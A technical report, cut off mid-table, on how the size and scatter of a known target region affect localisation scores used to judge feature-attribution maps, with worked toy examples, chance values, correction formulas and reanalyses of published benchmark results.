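# Testing attribution methods against a known target region: how the region's size and scatter affect the score

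## Attribution maps and target regions

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a number for each element of that input, such as a pixel or a word. Each number represents how much the element contributed to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these numbers as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the input's features. For an image, arranging the numbers in the shape of the image and colouring them in produces an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map.

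People use attribution maps to find out what a model responds to. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer detector trained partly on X-rays from a specialised cancer centre, which stamps the time in the corner of every image. Because the stamp predicts cancer, the detector may learn to rely on it. A map that highlights the corner would reveal this problem if the map is accurate. One way to test accuracy is to use inputs whose relevant region the test designer already knows, and measure how much of the map's attribution falls there.

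### A classifier with sixteen pixels

Take a grey image of four by four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Half of the images in the dataset are black all over. The other half have a white square of two by two pixels in the top-left corner. The task is to tell "square" from "blank", and suppose that training has produced a classifier with this score:

score = 3a + 2b + 1c

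Here a is the top-left pixel, b is its neighbour to the right and c is the pixel below a. The square's fourth pixel, d, has a weight of zero, and so do the twelve pixels outside the square. The classifier outputs "square" when the score exceeds 3. Since the score is 6 on every square and 0 on every blank, the classifier is always correct.

The attribution map for a square image is 3 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for the other thirteen pixels. For a blank image, the map depends on the method. A method that measures sensitivity still returns 3, 2 and 1, because each unit of brightness added to a, for example, would still raise the score by 3. A method that blackens each pixel and records the change in score returns all zeros, because every pixel is already black. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things.

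### The families of method

Nobody can read the contributions off a deep network with millions of weights in this way, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods for estimating them, most of which belong to a few families.

Gradient methods compute how steeply the score for a class rises or falls when each pixel changes slightly. The plain version takes the absolute value of that slope. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change along that line.

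Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer of the network, which form a set of small grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids together and discards negative values. The map is coarse because the grids are small. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared thirteen methods on eight image networks. On most of those networks, Grad-CAM's grid had 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covered 32 × 32 pixels.

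Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the model's output score drops at each position. LIME cuts the image into segments, switches random sets of them off and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of that model become the map. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when an element is added, taken over every order in which the elements could be added.

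Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that the relevance entering each neuron equals the relevance leaving it. AttnLRP adds the special rules that the original method, LRP, needs for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models.

Attention methods use the weights a transformer already computes to set how much each piece of the input draws on every other piece. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers into a single map. Attention weights also serve as maps in multiple instance learning, which trains a model on "bags" of items, such as the patches of a tissue slide, with one label for each bag.

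### Why there is no answer key

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey add that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method has its own built-in assumptions about matters such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a pixel to be absent.

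That is a reasonable explanation for the blank image above, but it does not justify every map. A map that assigned most of the attribution to the bottom-right pixel of the toy image would be wrong under any of these definitions. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about LIME and SHAP, which define attribution differently but would both be clearly bad explanations if they highlighted features the model does not use.

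Such an error is hard to catch in a real network because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the accidental correlations that the map should reveal are by definition unknown in natural data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations. They say many of these metrics are unreliable because they lack any external reference, and compare this to judging a clustering without labels.

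An obvious alternative is to delete the pixels that the map marks as important and see whether the model's score falls. Zhou and colleagues object that this test can mislead when either of two cues is enough for the prediction. Whichever cue the tester removes first will look useless because the other still supports the prediction. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises the concern that an image with a hole in it no longer resembles anything in the training data, so the score may change for that reason alone. A fall in the score can also be poor evidence that the map marked the important areas. In *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images, deleting the areas marked by five methods related to Grad-CAM lowered the model's raw score by between 0.518 and 1.687 on average across 172 high-scoring images, while deleting random areas lowered it by 1.906.

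A target region can help avoid these problems by providing an independent reference against which to check an attribution map. The designer of a benchmark chooses inputs in which some part is relevant by construction or by expert judgement, and records that part as a mask. It might be a shape drawn on a background, a watermark pasted into a photograph or a tumour outlined by a doctor. In the toy dataset, the natural target region is the white square.

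### Prevalence and dispersion

The rest of this report depends on two properties of a target region, prevalence and dispersion. Prevalence, written π, is the share of the input's elements that lie in the region. The white square covers four of the sixteen pixels, so π = 0.25. Dispersion is how far a region of a given size is broken up and spread over the input. Moving the four white pixels to the four corners of the image leaves π at 0.25 but splits the region into four pieces and triples the average distance between two of its pixels, from about 1.1 to about 3.4 pixel widths.

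Some designers fix both the prevalence and the dispersion of the target region. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) includes artificial bags, intended to mimic medical scans, in which exactly three items carry the signal and are always next to each other. Dispersion is therefore as low as possible, and prevalence is three divided by the size of the bag.

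Papers seldom use the word prevalence for this quantity. Zhou and colleagues call the part of the image that they alter the "effective region" and report its size as a percentage of the image. In one set of 1,000 photographs, Nishankar and colleagues report an area fraction of 0.59 for the bounding box around the object and a mean area of 0.18 for the mask that follows its exact outline. Prevalence therefore depends partly on how the target region is drawn.

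In multiple instance learning, the usual term is witness rate, which the survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) defines as the proportion of positive items in positive bags. *Multiple Instance Learning via Iterative Self-Paced Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) equates witness rate with the prevalence of positive items, and raises it in tissue slides by discarding some negative patches.

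For target regions, prevalence means the share of one image that the region covers, whereas a doctor would normally use the word for how common a class is in the dataset. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain a lesion. The class frequency is therefore 0.5, but the prevalence for a lesion with a radius of 5 millimetres is small because the lesion covers little of the image.

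### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Pixel d of the toy image is white in every square and black in every blank, so it predicts the label perfectly, but the classifier gives it no weight. This makes it unclear whether the pixel belongs in the ground truth.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two definitions of ground truth. The first covers the elements responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, so it includes d. The second covers the elements that influence the trained model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship, and it excludes d. They adopt the second.

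Other benchmark designers adopt the first. *GECOBench* (2024) changes the gendered words in sentences, trains models to classify the sentences by gender, and declares the altered words the only viable ground truth. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend a similar criterion, that any feature a method marks as important should have a statistical association with the label. They argue that diagnosing a dataset or making a scientific discovery requires this information. They also doubt that "using a feature" is a clear idea, since a model may put weight on a feature that is unrelated to the label (a suppressor variable) to cancel noise in another feature.

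Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the choice can be part of the attribution method itself. Shapley values require some way of filling in absent features, such as drawing the missing values independently of the known ones or inferring them from the known ones. For a square in the toy dataset, the independent version gives a, b, c and d credits of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The inferring version gives each pixel 0.75, because any one of the four reveals the other three. Both sets add up to 3, the difference between this image's score and the average score. Only the independent version gives no credit to d, the pixel that the classifier ignores.

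Chen and colleagues argue from two experiments that neither version is right in general. In the first, they used a model that predicted whether loan applicants would default, and reset the applicants' features to average values in order of attributed importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version. In the second, the label was a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the inferring version found more of the 40. Someone who wants to change a bank's decision needs to know how the model uses the features, whereas a biologist choosing genes to study needs to know which genes the response depends on.

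### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is faithful if it matches what the model uses, and plausible if it matches what people expect the model to use. For the toy classifier, the faithful map gives the first three pixels scores of 3, 2 and 1, and gives d a score of 0. Someone who knows only that the task is to detect a white square would probably find a map with equal scores on all four pixels more convincing.

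The gap can be much wider than one pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that could rely on either the body of the car or the highway behind it, and would score well either way as long as the two appear together. If it relies on the highway, a map that outlines the car looks plausible but is wrong. Something similar may have happened in the colonoscopy audit. Across all 1,000 images in *endoExplain*, Eigen-CAM's maps overlapped best with the lesions, yet deleting the areas they marked raised the model's score slightly on average.

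Sources differ on whether agreement with a target region measures faithfulness or plausibility. In a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, tests on synthetic data with a single valid rationale count as tests of faithfulness, and comparisons with human annotations count as tests of plausibility. Lago and colleagues class overlap with a synthetic lesion as plausibility, even though they know exactly where each lesion lies. Their label is safer, because knowing the lesion's exact position removes annotation error but does not establish that the detector uses the lesion.

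### The inference behind the benchmarks

To get from overlap to faithfulness, a benchmark designer needs an argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The target region contains the information that determines the label.
2. The model predicts the label accurately, so it uses the region.
3. The model uses nothing outside the region.
4. A faithful map therefore highlights the region, and a map that scores badly is unfaithful.

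Using a target region as ground truth depends on inferring from a model's accuracy that it uses the designed features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumption as the model learning to use "all and only" those features, and gives a small counterexample. The dataset had two classes with one image each. Each image contained one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both counted as ground truth. The trained network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time with only the edge objects visible, but did no better than guessing with only the central objects. The example shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the designed features, though two images can't show how often this happens.

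Zhou and colleagues found a related problem in an existing benchmark of dog and bird images. Its designers had paired each animal with a background and treated the background as the correct target, but a model trained on those images could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animal alone.

Which step of the argument is in doubt depends on the design of the test. With chest X-rays, brain scans and tissue slides, an expert's outline may omit relevant signs of disease that lie elsewhere. With rendered scenes and questions about them, the designer may not be able to tell which objects a model needs in order to answer. Designers plant artefacts to try to ensure that a model can reach high accuracy only by using the target region. With mosaics of several photographs and simple shapes on structured backgrounds, the model may also use evidence outside the region. A neighbouring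 photograph in a mosaic may contain evidence for the class, and *EXACT* (2024) points out that background pixels correlated with a shape can help a model. A designer can also take the ground truth from the model, instead of inferring it from accuracy, by setting the network's weights by hand or measuring how the model responds when parts of the input are removed.

In all of these designs, the final step, from a faithful map to a good score, is open to doubt. A map that carries no information about the model will still have some marks inside the target, and how many depends on how much of the input the target fills.

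## Localisation scores and the share of the input that the target fills

A localisation score is a single number computed from an attribution map and a target region. When the target fills 1% of an image, a map of pure noise gets about 0.01 on some localisation scores and 0.5 on another. This is the chance value for each score, and a method's result counts as evidence only if it is higher than that value.

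Suppose an input has N elements, of which K lie in the target, so the target fills a share π = K/N of the input. Shuffling the attributions at random over the elements removes any link between the map and the input. A score's chance value is its average after this shuffling.

### Six scores and their chance values

The pointing game counts an image as a hit if the element with the highest attribution lies in the target, and the score is the share of images that are hits. After shuffling, the highest value is equally likely to land on any of the N elements, so it lands in the target with probability K/N, which is the prevalence π. The chance value for a set of images is their average prevalence.

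Mass accuracy uses the whole map:

mass accuracy = sum of attributions in the target ÷ sum of all attributions

After shuffling, each element holds 1/N of the total on average, so the K target elements together hold an average share of K/N = π. A map with the same value everywhere scores exactly π.

Rank accuracy depends on the order of the attributions, not their size. It is the share of the K elements with the highest attributions that lie in the target. Under a random ranking, each of the K lies there with probability π, so the chance value is again π.

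Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), compares the target with a set of elements selected from the map. It is the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the selected set is the top K elements and m of them lie in the target, then IoU = m/(2K − m). This equals r/(2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so for a single image the two scores carry the same information. The chance value of r is π, which gives a chance IoU of about π/(2 − π). This is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. For the four-by-four toy image the formula gives 0.14 and the exact average is 0.16, but the gap is negligible for large images. If the selected set is some other share q of the input, the chance IoU is about qπ/(q + π − qπ).

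The last two scores need no cut-off. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as we go down the list of elements from the highest attribution. Precision is the share of the elements so far that lie in the target, and recall is the share of the target found so far. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. In a shuffled list, precision stays near π throughout, so the area is about π too.

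The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen target element has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen element outside the target, with ties counting as half. If the attributions are shuffled, either element is equally likely to have the higher one, so the chance value is 0.5 whatever share of the input the target fills.

The table lists all six scores for the toy classifier's faithful map, in which the four pixels of the white square have attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

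| Score | Formula for one input | Chance value | Faithful toy map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the top element lies in the target, otherwise 0 | π | 1 |
| Mass accuracy | attribution in the target ÷ total attribution | π | 1 |
| Rank accuracy | target elements among the top K ÷ K | π | 0.77 |
| IoU of the top K | elements in both sets ÷ elements in either | about π/(2 − π) | 0.63 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | average precision over all levels of recall | about π | 0.81 |
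| Area under the ROC curve | probability that a target element outranks an outside element | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The map is exactly right about the classifier, yet it gets less than 1 on four of the six scores because pixel d has a value of zero, the same as the twelve pixels outside the target. Rank accuracy uses the top four pixels, and the fourth has to be chosen arbitrarily from these thirteen zeros. The table shows rank accuracy and IoU averaged over the possible choices.

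Ties of this kind may explain a result in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues, 2021), which scored four attribution methods against bounding boxes on photographs of cats and dogs. Grad-CAM often had the highest mass accuracy, but its rank accuracy was consistently lower than the others'. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that its strongest attributions lie outside the boxes. However, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a box may contain more pixels than the map has non-zero values. Pixels tied at zero, from anywhere in the image, would then fill the rest of the top K and lower the rank accuracy, even if every non-zero pixel were inside the box.

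The area under the ROC curve has the same chance value for any target size, but it can be high even when many background pixels rank above a small target. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them in the target, and a map ranks 495 background pixels (one in twenty) above the entire target and the rest below it. The area under the ROC curve is 0.95, but rank accuracy is 0 because none of the top 100 pixels lies in the target, and the area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.09.

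### Why pixel accuracy misleads for small targets

Some papers also report pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that are either in both the selected set and the target or in neither. When the target is small, nearly all the pixels counted as correct are background pixels outside the selected set.

When the target fills 1% of the input, a map that selects nothing has a pixel accuracy of 0.99. A map that selects the whole target plus an equal area of background has the same accuracy, although it is far more useful. A random selection of the same size as the target scores 1 − 2π(1 − π), or 0.98, where π is the share of the input that the target fills. The mean absolute error between the map and the mask has the same weakness, since an all-zero map has an error of only π.

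Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report both pixel accuracy and IoU. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1, selected the pixels above each of 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and averaged the results. On the image network ViT-Base, their method, ERIG, had an IoU of 0.120, about 17 times the 0.007 of an earlier method, IDGI. Their pixel accuracies differed by only 0.009, at 0.705 for ERIG and 0.696 for IDGI.

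The IoU figures also need careful interpretation because most thresholds probably selected almost nothing from the IDGI maps. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients, which concentrates the attribution on a few pixels. A tiny selection has a low IoU even if every selected pixel is correct. The two methods scored almost the same, 0.693 for ERIG and 0.692 for IDGI, on a test that reveals pixels in order of attribution and tracks the model's confidence. That test depends only on the order of the pixels, whereas thresholds set as a fraction of the highest value depend on how far that value exceeds the others. Selecting the top K pixels removes this problem because the same number is selected from every map.

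### Negative attributions and empty maps

Many methods give negative attributions to elements that lower the model's output. The pointing game and rank-based scores can use these values unchanged, placing negative elements at the bottom of the ranking. Mass accuracy needs a rule for handling them, because a total that mixes positive and negative values can't be divided into shares.

Suppose a map has attributions of 3, 2 and 1 inside the target, 2 and −4 outside it, and zeros elsewhere. With the signs kept, the target holds 6 out of a total of 4, a "share" of 1.5. Counting only positive attributions gives 6/8, or 0.75. Taking absolute values gives 6/12, or 0.5, and squaring the values gives 14/34, or 0.41.

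Published work uses all of the last three conventions. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) count only positive attributions. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values. Schaaf and colleagues square the values of the three colour channels and add them to get one number per pixel. The right convention depends on the claim being tested. If the target is supposed to contain evidence for the class, positive attributions are the relevant ones. If it is supposed to contain everything that affects the output, a strong negative attribution outside it should count against the map, or against the assumption that the model ignores the background.

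Mass accuracy is undefined when the total attribution is zero. This happens when positive and negative attributions cancel, or when the map is zero everywhere. Grad-CAM produces an all-zero map if its weighted sum is negative at every position, and a method that blackens pixels produces one for the blank toy image.

Rescaling can create more undefined cases. Nishankar and colleagues rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which is impossible if all values are equal. They checked 100 images on each of eight networks. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, returned a constant map for 78 images on MaxViT-S, for 10 to 16 images on each of three other networks, and for none on the remaining four.

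How a tester handles empty maps can decide the result. For example, a method might score 0.80 on 22 images and return an empty map on the other 78, with a prevalence of 0.18 throughout. Its average is 0.80 if the tester drops the empty maps, 0.18 if they count as zero, and 0.32 if they count as chance (0.18).

The rescaling also changes the mass accuracy of maps that are not constant. A map with a value of 10 on every target pixel and 1 on every other pixel becomes a map of ones and zeros, with a perfect mass accuracy, and so does a map with values of 1.01 and 1. The effect was probably small for the gradient and Grad-CAM maps in the benchmark, since such maps usually contain values close to zero already, but it would matter for a method whose maps are nearly flat.

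### One contrast, three target sizes

A chance value is the score expected from a map that contains no information about the target's location. Prevalence also affects the scores of informative maps, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose a map gives every target pixel 10 times the attribution of any other pixel. The contrast, meaning the average attribution inside the target divided by the average outside, is therefore 10. In units of the outside value, the target holds 10π per pixel of the image and the rest holds 1 − π, so

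mass accuracy = 10π / (10π + 1 − π)

If each target pixel gets ten times the attribution of each background pixel, the share of total attribution inside the target is 0.09 when the target fills 1% of the image, 0.53 at 10% and 0.91 at 50%. A reader who saw only these scores might call the map a failure at 1% and a success at 50%, although it separates target from background equally well at all three sizes. The pointing game, rank accuracy and both areas under curves are 1 at every size, because every target pixel outranks every background pixel. These scores don't vary with target size because they ignore how large the difference in attribution is, so they would also be 1 if target pixels got only 1.01 times the attribution of background pixels.

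### Three corrections

A tester can adjust a mass accuracy s for prevalence π in at least three ways. One is to divide s by π. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner et al., 2020) uses this size-weighted form. Another is to subtract the chance value, π, and divide by the largest possible gain over chance, giving (s − π)/(1 − π). The third is the odds ratio, which divides the odds s/(1 − s) by the odds π/(1 − π). The table shows all three adjusted scores for the map with a contrast of 10.

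| Prevalence | Mass accuracy s | s/π | (s − π)/(1 − π) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9.2 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 10 |

Dividing by π reverses the original trend, so the map now looks best on the smallest target. This happens because s cannot exceed 1, which limits s/π to 100 for a target that fills 1% of the input and to 2 for one that fills 50%. Dividing by π assumes that an equally good map captures the same multiple of the target's area at every size, which no map can do once the target is large. For very small targets, however, s/π is close to the contrast.

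Subtracting chance gives noise a score of 0 and a perfect map a score of 1 at every prevalence, but the scores in between still rise with the size of the target. The corrected score does not depend on target size for a different kind of map, which places a fixed share w of its attribution on the target and spreads the rest evenly over the whole image. Its mass accuracy is w + (1 − w)π, and the correction recovers w exactly. With w = 0.5, the mass accuracies at the three sizes are 0.505, 0.55 and 0.75, and the corrected score is always 0.5.

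The odds ratio is 10 in every row because it equals the contrast. The odds s/(1 − s) are the total attribution inside the target divided by the total outside, and dividing them by π/(1 − π) gives the ratio of the averages per pixel. Using this correction therefore means assuming that a method of constant quality has the same contrast on small and large targets. That assumption is false for the map with w = 0.5, whose odds ratio falls from 101 to 11 to 3 as the target grows.

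So neither correction is neutral, and real methods may not fit either assumption. In an idealised Grad-CAM map with cells of 32 × 32 pixels, a target of 16 × 16 pixels might lie inside one cell. Even if the map puts all its attribution on that cell, the mass accuracy is 0.25, because the target fills a quarter of the cell. A target that exactly fills four cells could score 1. Both the contrast and the share on target change with size only because of the map's resolution. The same would happen if the target kept its size but was split into pieces.

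The odds ratio also has practical drawbacks. It is infinite when no attribution lies outside the target, and it is sensitive when mass accuracy is close to 1, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles it. It also makes no sense for a single round of the pointing game, because the score can only be 0 or 1.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a package that generates time series with a known target window and can normalise both areas under curves for prevalence. In the package's example dataset, the window fills 30% of the series, so noise would produce an uncorrected precision-recall area of 0.3. The package also includes a score from eye-tracking research that rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values inside the target. Noise scores 0 on average at any prevalence, but the score of a good map still depends on target size. The map with a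 contrast of 10 scores 9.9, 3 and 1 at the three sizes in the table. A map with a contrast of 2 would get the same scores, because rescaling removes the difference between the two maps.

### Averaging over images of different prevalence

Benchmarks usually report one average per method over many images. If prevalence varies between the images, the choice of correction can determine which method ranks first. An invented example has two methods and two images, one with a target that fills 1% of the image and one with a target that fills 50%. Method A has a contrast of 10 on both images, while method B has a contrast of 20 on the small target and 4 on the large one.

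| Average over the two images | Method A | Method B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.50 | 0.48 | A |
| s/π | 5.5 | 9.2 | B |
| (s − π)/(1 − π) | 0.45 | 0.38 | A |
| Odds ratio, ordinary average | 10 | 12 | B |
| Odds ratio, geometric average | 10 | 8.9 | A |

Uncorrected mass accuracy gives most weight to differences on the large target, because both methods score low on the small one. Dividing by π gives most weight to the small target instead. With the odds ratio, which method scores higher overall depends on the kind of average used. In the geometric average, which is the square root of the product of the two values, a doubling on one image cancels a halving on the other.

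The average score also depends on the mix of images. If nine images in ten have the small target, the average mass accuracy is 0.17 for A and 0.23 for B, so B now leads even without correction. Two benchmarks could rank the same two methods in opposite orders just because one contains more small objects. Unlike a single average, separate scores for small and large targets would show that A is better on one kind and B on the other.

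Changing the target has similar effects. Schaaf and colleagues enlarged some of their target regions by 50% because the regions were small and some methods gave blurred maps. This penalises blurred maps less, but it also raises the chance value by half. When their networks had learned to recognise cat pictures by a ball pasted into them, rank accuracy for the cat fell only slightly. They suggest chance as a possible explanation, because the cat's box often covered a large part of the picture and high attributions could easily fall inside it by accident.

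### Boxes and masks on eight networks

An August 2026 benchmark of thirteen methods by Nishankar and colleagues shows how much a high chance value can obscure. One of its eight networks, ResNet-50, is convolutional, and the rest are transformers of various designs, some with convolutions. Not every method works on every network, because methods that read attention weights need a suitable attention matrix.

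For the pointing game, the target was the rectangular box around each object. The boxes fill 0.59 of the image on average, so the chance score is also 0.59, and a random map scored 0.61 in the test. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92. Grad-CAM reached 1.00 on three other networks. Several scores that might look like moderate success were close to chance. For example, plain gradients scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on four of the transformers.

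They then replaced the boxes with the outline masks, which lower the average prevalence to 0.18. Judging by these averages, roughly 70% of a typical box is background. They also replaced the pointing game with mass accuracy. To limit the computation, they did this for only six methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and four that use gradients directly. The table shows Grad-CAM next to VarGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much the gradient varies at each pixel.

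| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing (boxes) | VarGrad, pointing (boxes) | Grad-CAM, mass (masks) | VarGrad, mass (masks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
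| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the boxes, and that no method locates the object strongly at the pixel level.

The first conclusion is hard to establish from this comparison because the target and the score changed together. A blurred map with its peak on the object would score 1 in the pointing game on either boxes or masks, and would score lower only under mass accuracy. Running the pointing game on the masks, or mass accuracy on the boxes, would separate the two causes. The ranking of the two methods also changed less than their scores. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks in the pointing game and on five under mass accuracy.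 The additional network is MobileViT, where Grad-CAM led by 1.00 to 0.90 in the pointing game but tied with VarGrad under mass accuracy.

The second conclusion depends on what counts as strong when the target is small. At a prevalence of 0.18, a map with a contrast of 10 has a mass accuracy of only 0.69. If we treat the averages as coming from one image, Grad-CAM's 0.60 on MaxViT-S corresponds to a contrast of about 7, and its 0.51 on Swin-B to just under 5. Those maps put at least 40% of their attribution outside the object, but they still give an object pixel several times as much as a background pixel.

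The evidence that Grad-CAM fails on the two EfficientViT networks is stronger, since the failure appears under both scores. On EfficientViT-B2 it scored below chance in the pointing game, and its mass accuracy of 0.27 corresponds to a contrast of only 1.7. Nishankar and colleagues trace the failure to the form of attention in these networks, which lets every position draw on the whole image. They measured the final features on 20 images and found them much more evenly spread than in Swin-B. Grad-CAM then formed sharp peaks in the wrong places, often in the corners of the image, which a central box does not cover.

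An almost flat map can also score well in the pointing game, because only the location of its peak counts. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, scored 0.92 on EfficientViT-B1. Nishankar and colleagues did not compute its mass accuracy, but they measured how concentrated its maps were with a Gini-type coefficient, which is 0 for a flat map and was below 0.04 for RISE on every network. If this is the standard Gini coefficient G, a region with prevalence π can hold at most π + G of the attribution, so RISE's average mass accuracy on the masks could not have exceeded about 0.22.

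High chance values and scores near the maximum also make rankings less reliable. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game scores on each network and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They take this as evidence that rankings do not carry over well from one type of network to another. Some of the disagreement may come from the score, because many methods differ by only a few hundredths near 1 or near 0.6. In their significance test, the best-ranked method, SmoothGrad, differed significantly from only two of the other ten.

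### The centre of the image as a control

Shuffling gives the right chance value for a map that is equally likely to highlight any position. Real maps often highlight some positions more than others, and targets are often near the centre because photographers tend to put their subject there. A method that always highlights the centre can then score higher than the shuffled map without responding to the model or the image.

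The size of this advantage depends on how often each position lies in the target. Let p(x) be the share of images whose target covers position x. A fixed map with its peak at x scores p(x) in the pointing game. The average of p(x) over all positions is the average prevalence π, so noise scores π. The best fixed map scores the largest value of p(x), which may be much higher than π when targets lie near the centre.

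Trędowicz and colleagues measured the effect directly. They tested attribution methods on VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of a video as one long sequence. The test used 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. As a control, they scored a map that highlights the centre of the frame and is the same for every clip and every model. They also scored a random map. These are the results for the middle-sized version of the network:

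| Map | Pointing game | IoU of the top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Centre | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to this type of network, and Trędowicz and colleagues propose READ. The random map's results agree with the formulas for chance. Its pointing score suggests a prevalence of 0.44, and with π = 0.44 and q = 0.25, the IoU formula gives 0.19.

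All four methods look successful when compared with the random map. Integrated gradients only matches the centre map in the pointing game, Layer-CAM scores lower than it, and both score lower on IoU. MambaLRP keeps a clear lead over the centre map in the pointing game, but its lead on IoU shrinks to 0.03. Trędowicz and colleagues did not measure the centre map's mass accuracy, so READ's 0.86 on that score, the highest of the four methods, can be compared only with the random map's 0.49.

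A method that only matches a fixed map in the pointing game can still be informative. When Trędowicz and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the maps from integrated gradients changed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.01, whereas the centre map by definition stayed the same. They also restored and removed parts of each frame in order of attribution and measured the difference in the network's output. On clips from the same dataset, integrated gradients scored 0.205, Layer-CAM 0.281 and the centre map 0.101. Both methods' maps therefore reflected something about the model that a pointing game with central targets could not detect. The centre map also scored higher than a random map, which scored −0.031, presumably because the network does rely on the middle of the frame.

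A method's tendency to favour one position can also lower its score. In another test, the target was the stretch of an instructional video that shows one step of a task, and a method scored a hit if the frame with the highest attribution fell within that stretch. The steps filled about half of the frames, but Layer-CAM scored only 0.18 on the same version of the network. On videos from that dataset, it gave the first frame the highest attribution 72% of the time. Trędowicz and colleagues link this tendency to the order in which the network processes the frames, since the first frame comes immediately before the point where the classifier reads the result.

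Nishankar and colleagues did not include a centre map, but a single dot in the middle of the image would probably have scored well above 0.61. Their boxes fill 59% of the image on average, and any box that covers more than half of an image must span more than half of its width and height, so it contains the central point. The dot may also have beaten plain gradients on the four transformers where gradients scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

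## Compact and scattered targets of equal size

Prevalence determines the chance value of most localisation scores, but not the score a good map can reach. Suppose one target is a single block and another consists of many small pieces with the same total area. Noise scores about the same on both, but an informative map may do far better on the block. Scattered targets are common in benchmarks, such as altered words in a sentence, several objects in a rendered scene or patches of tumour tissue on a slide. Scatter can lower the score because a coarse map smears each small piece into its surroundings, and because one piece may be enough for the model's prediction.

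### Three measures of dispersion

The simplest measure of scatter is the number of connected pieces, which depends on whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected. Another is boundary length per area, which is the number of pixel sides where the target meets the background divided by the number of target pixels. The mean distance over all pairs of target pixels measures how widely the region spreads.

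These measures can give conflicting results. For example, two targets in a 40 × 40 pixel image might each cover 64 pixels. One is a square outline, 17 pixels wide and one pixel thick. The other is two solid blocks of 8 × 4 pixels, set two pixels in from opposite corners of the image.

| Measure | Outline | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Connected pieces | 1 | 2 |
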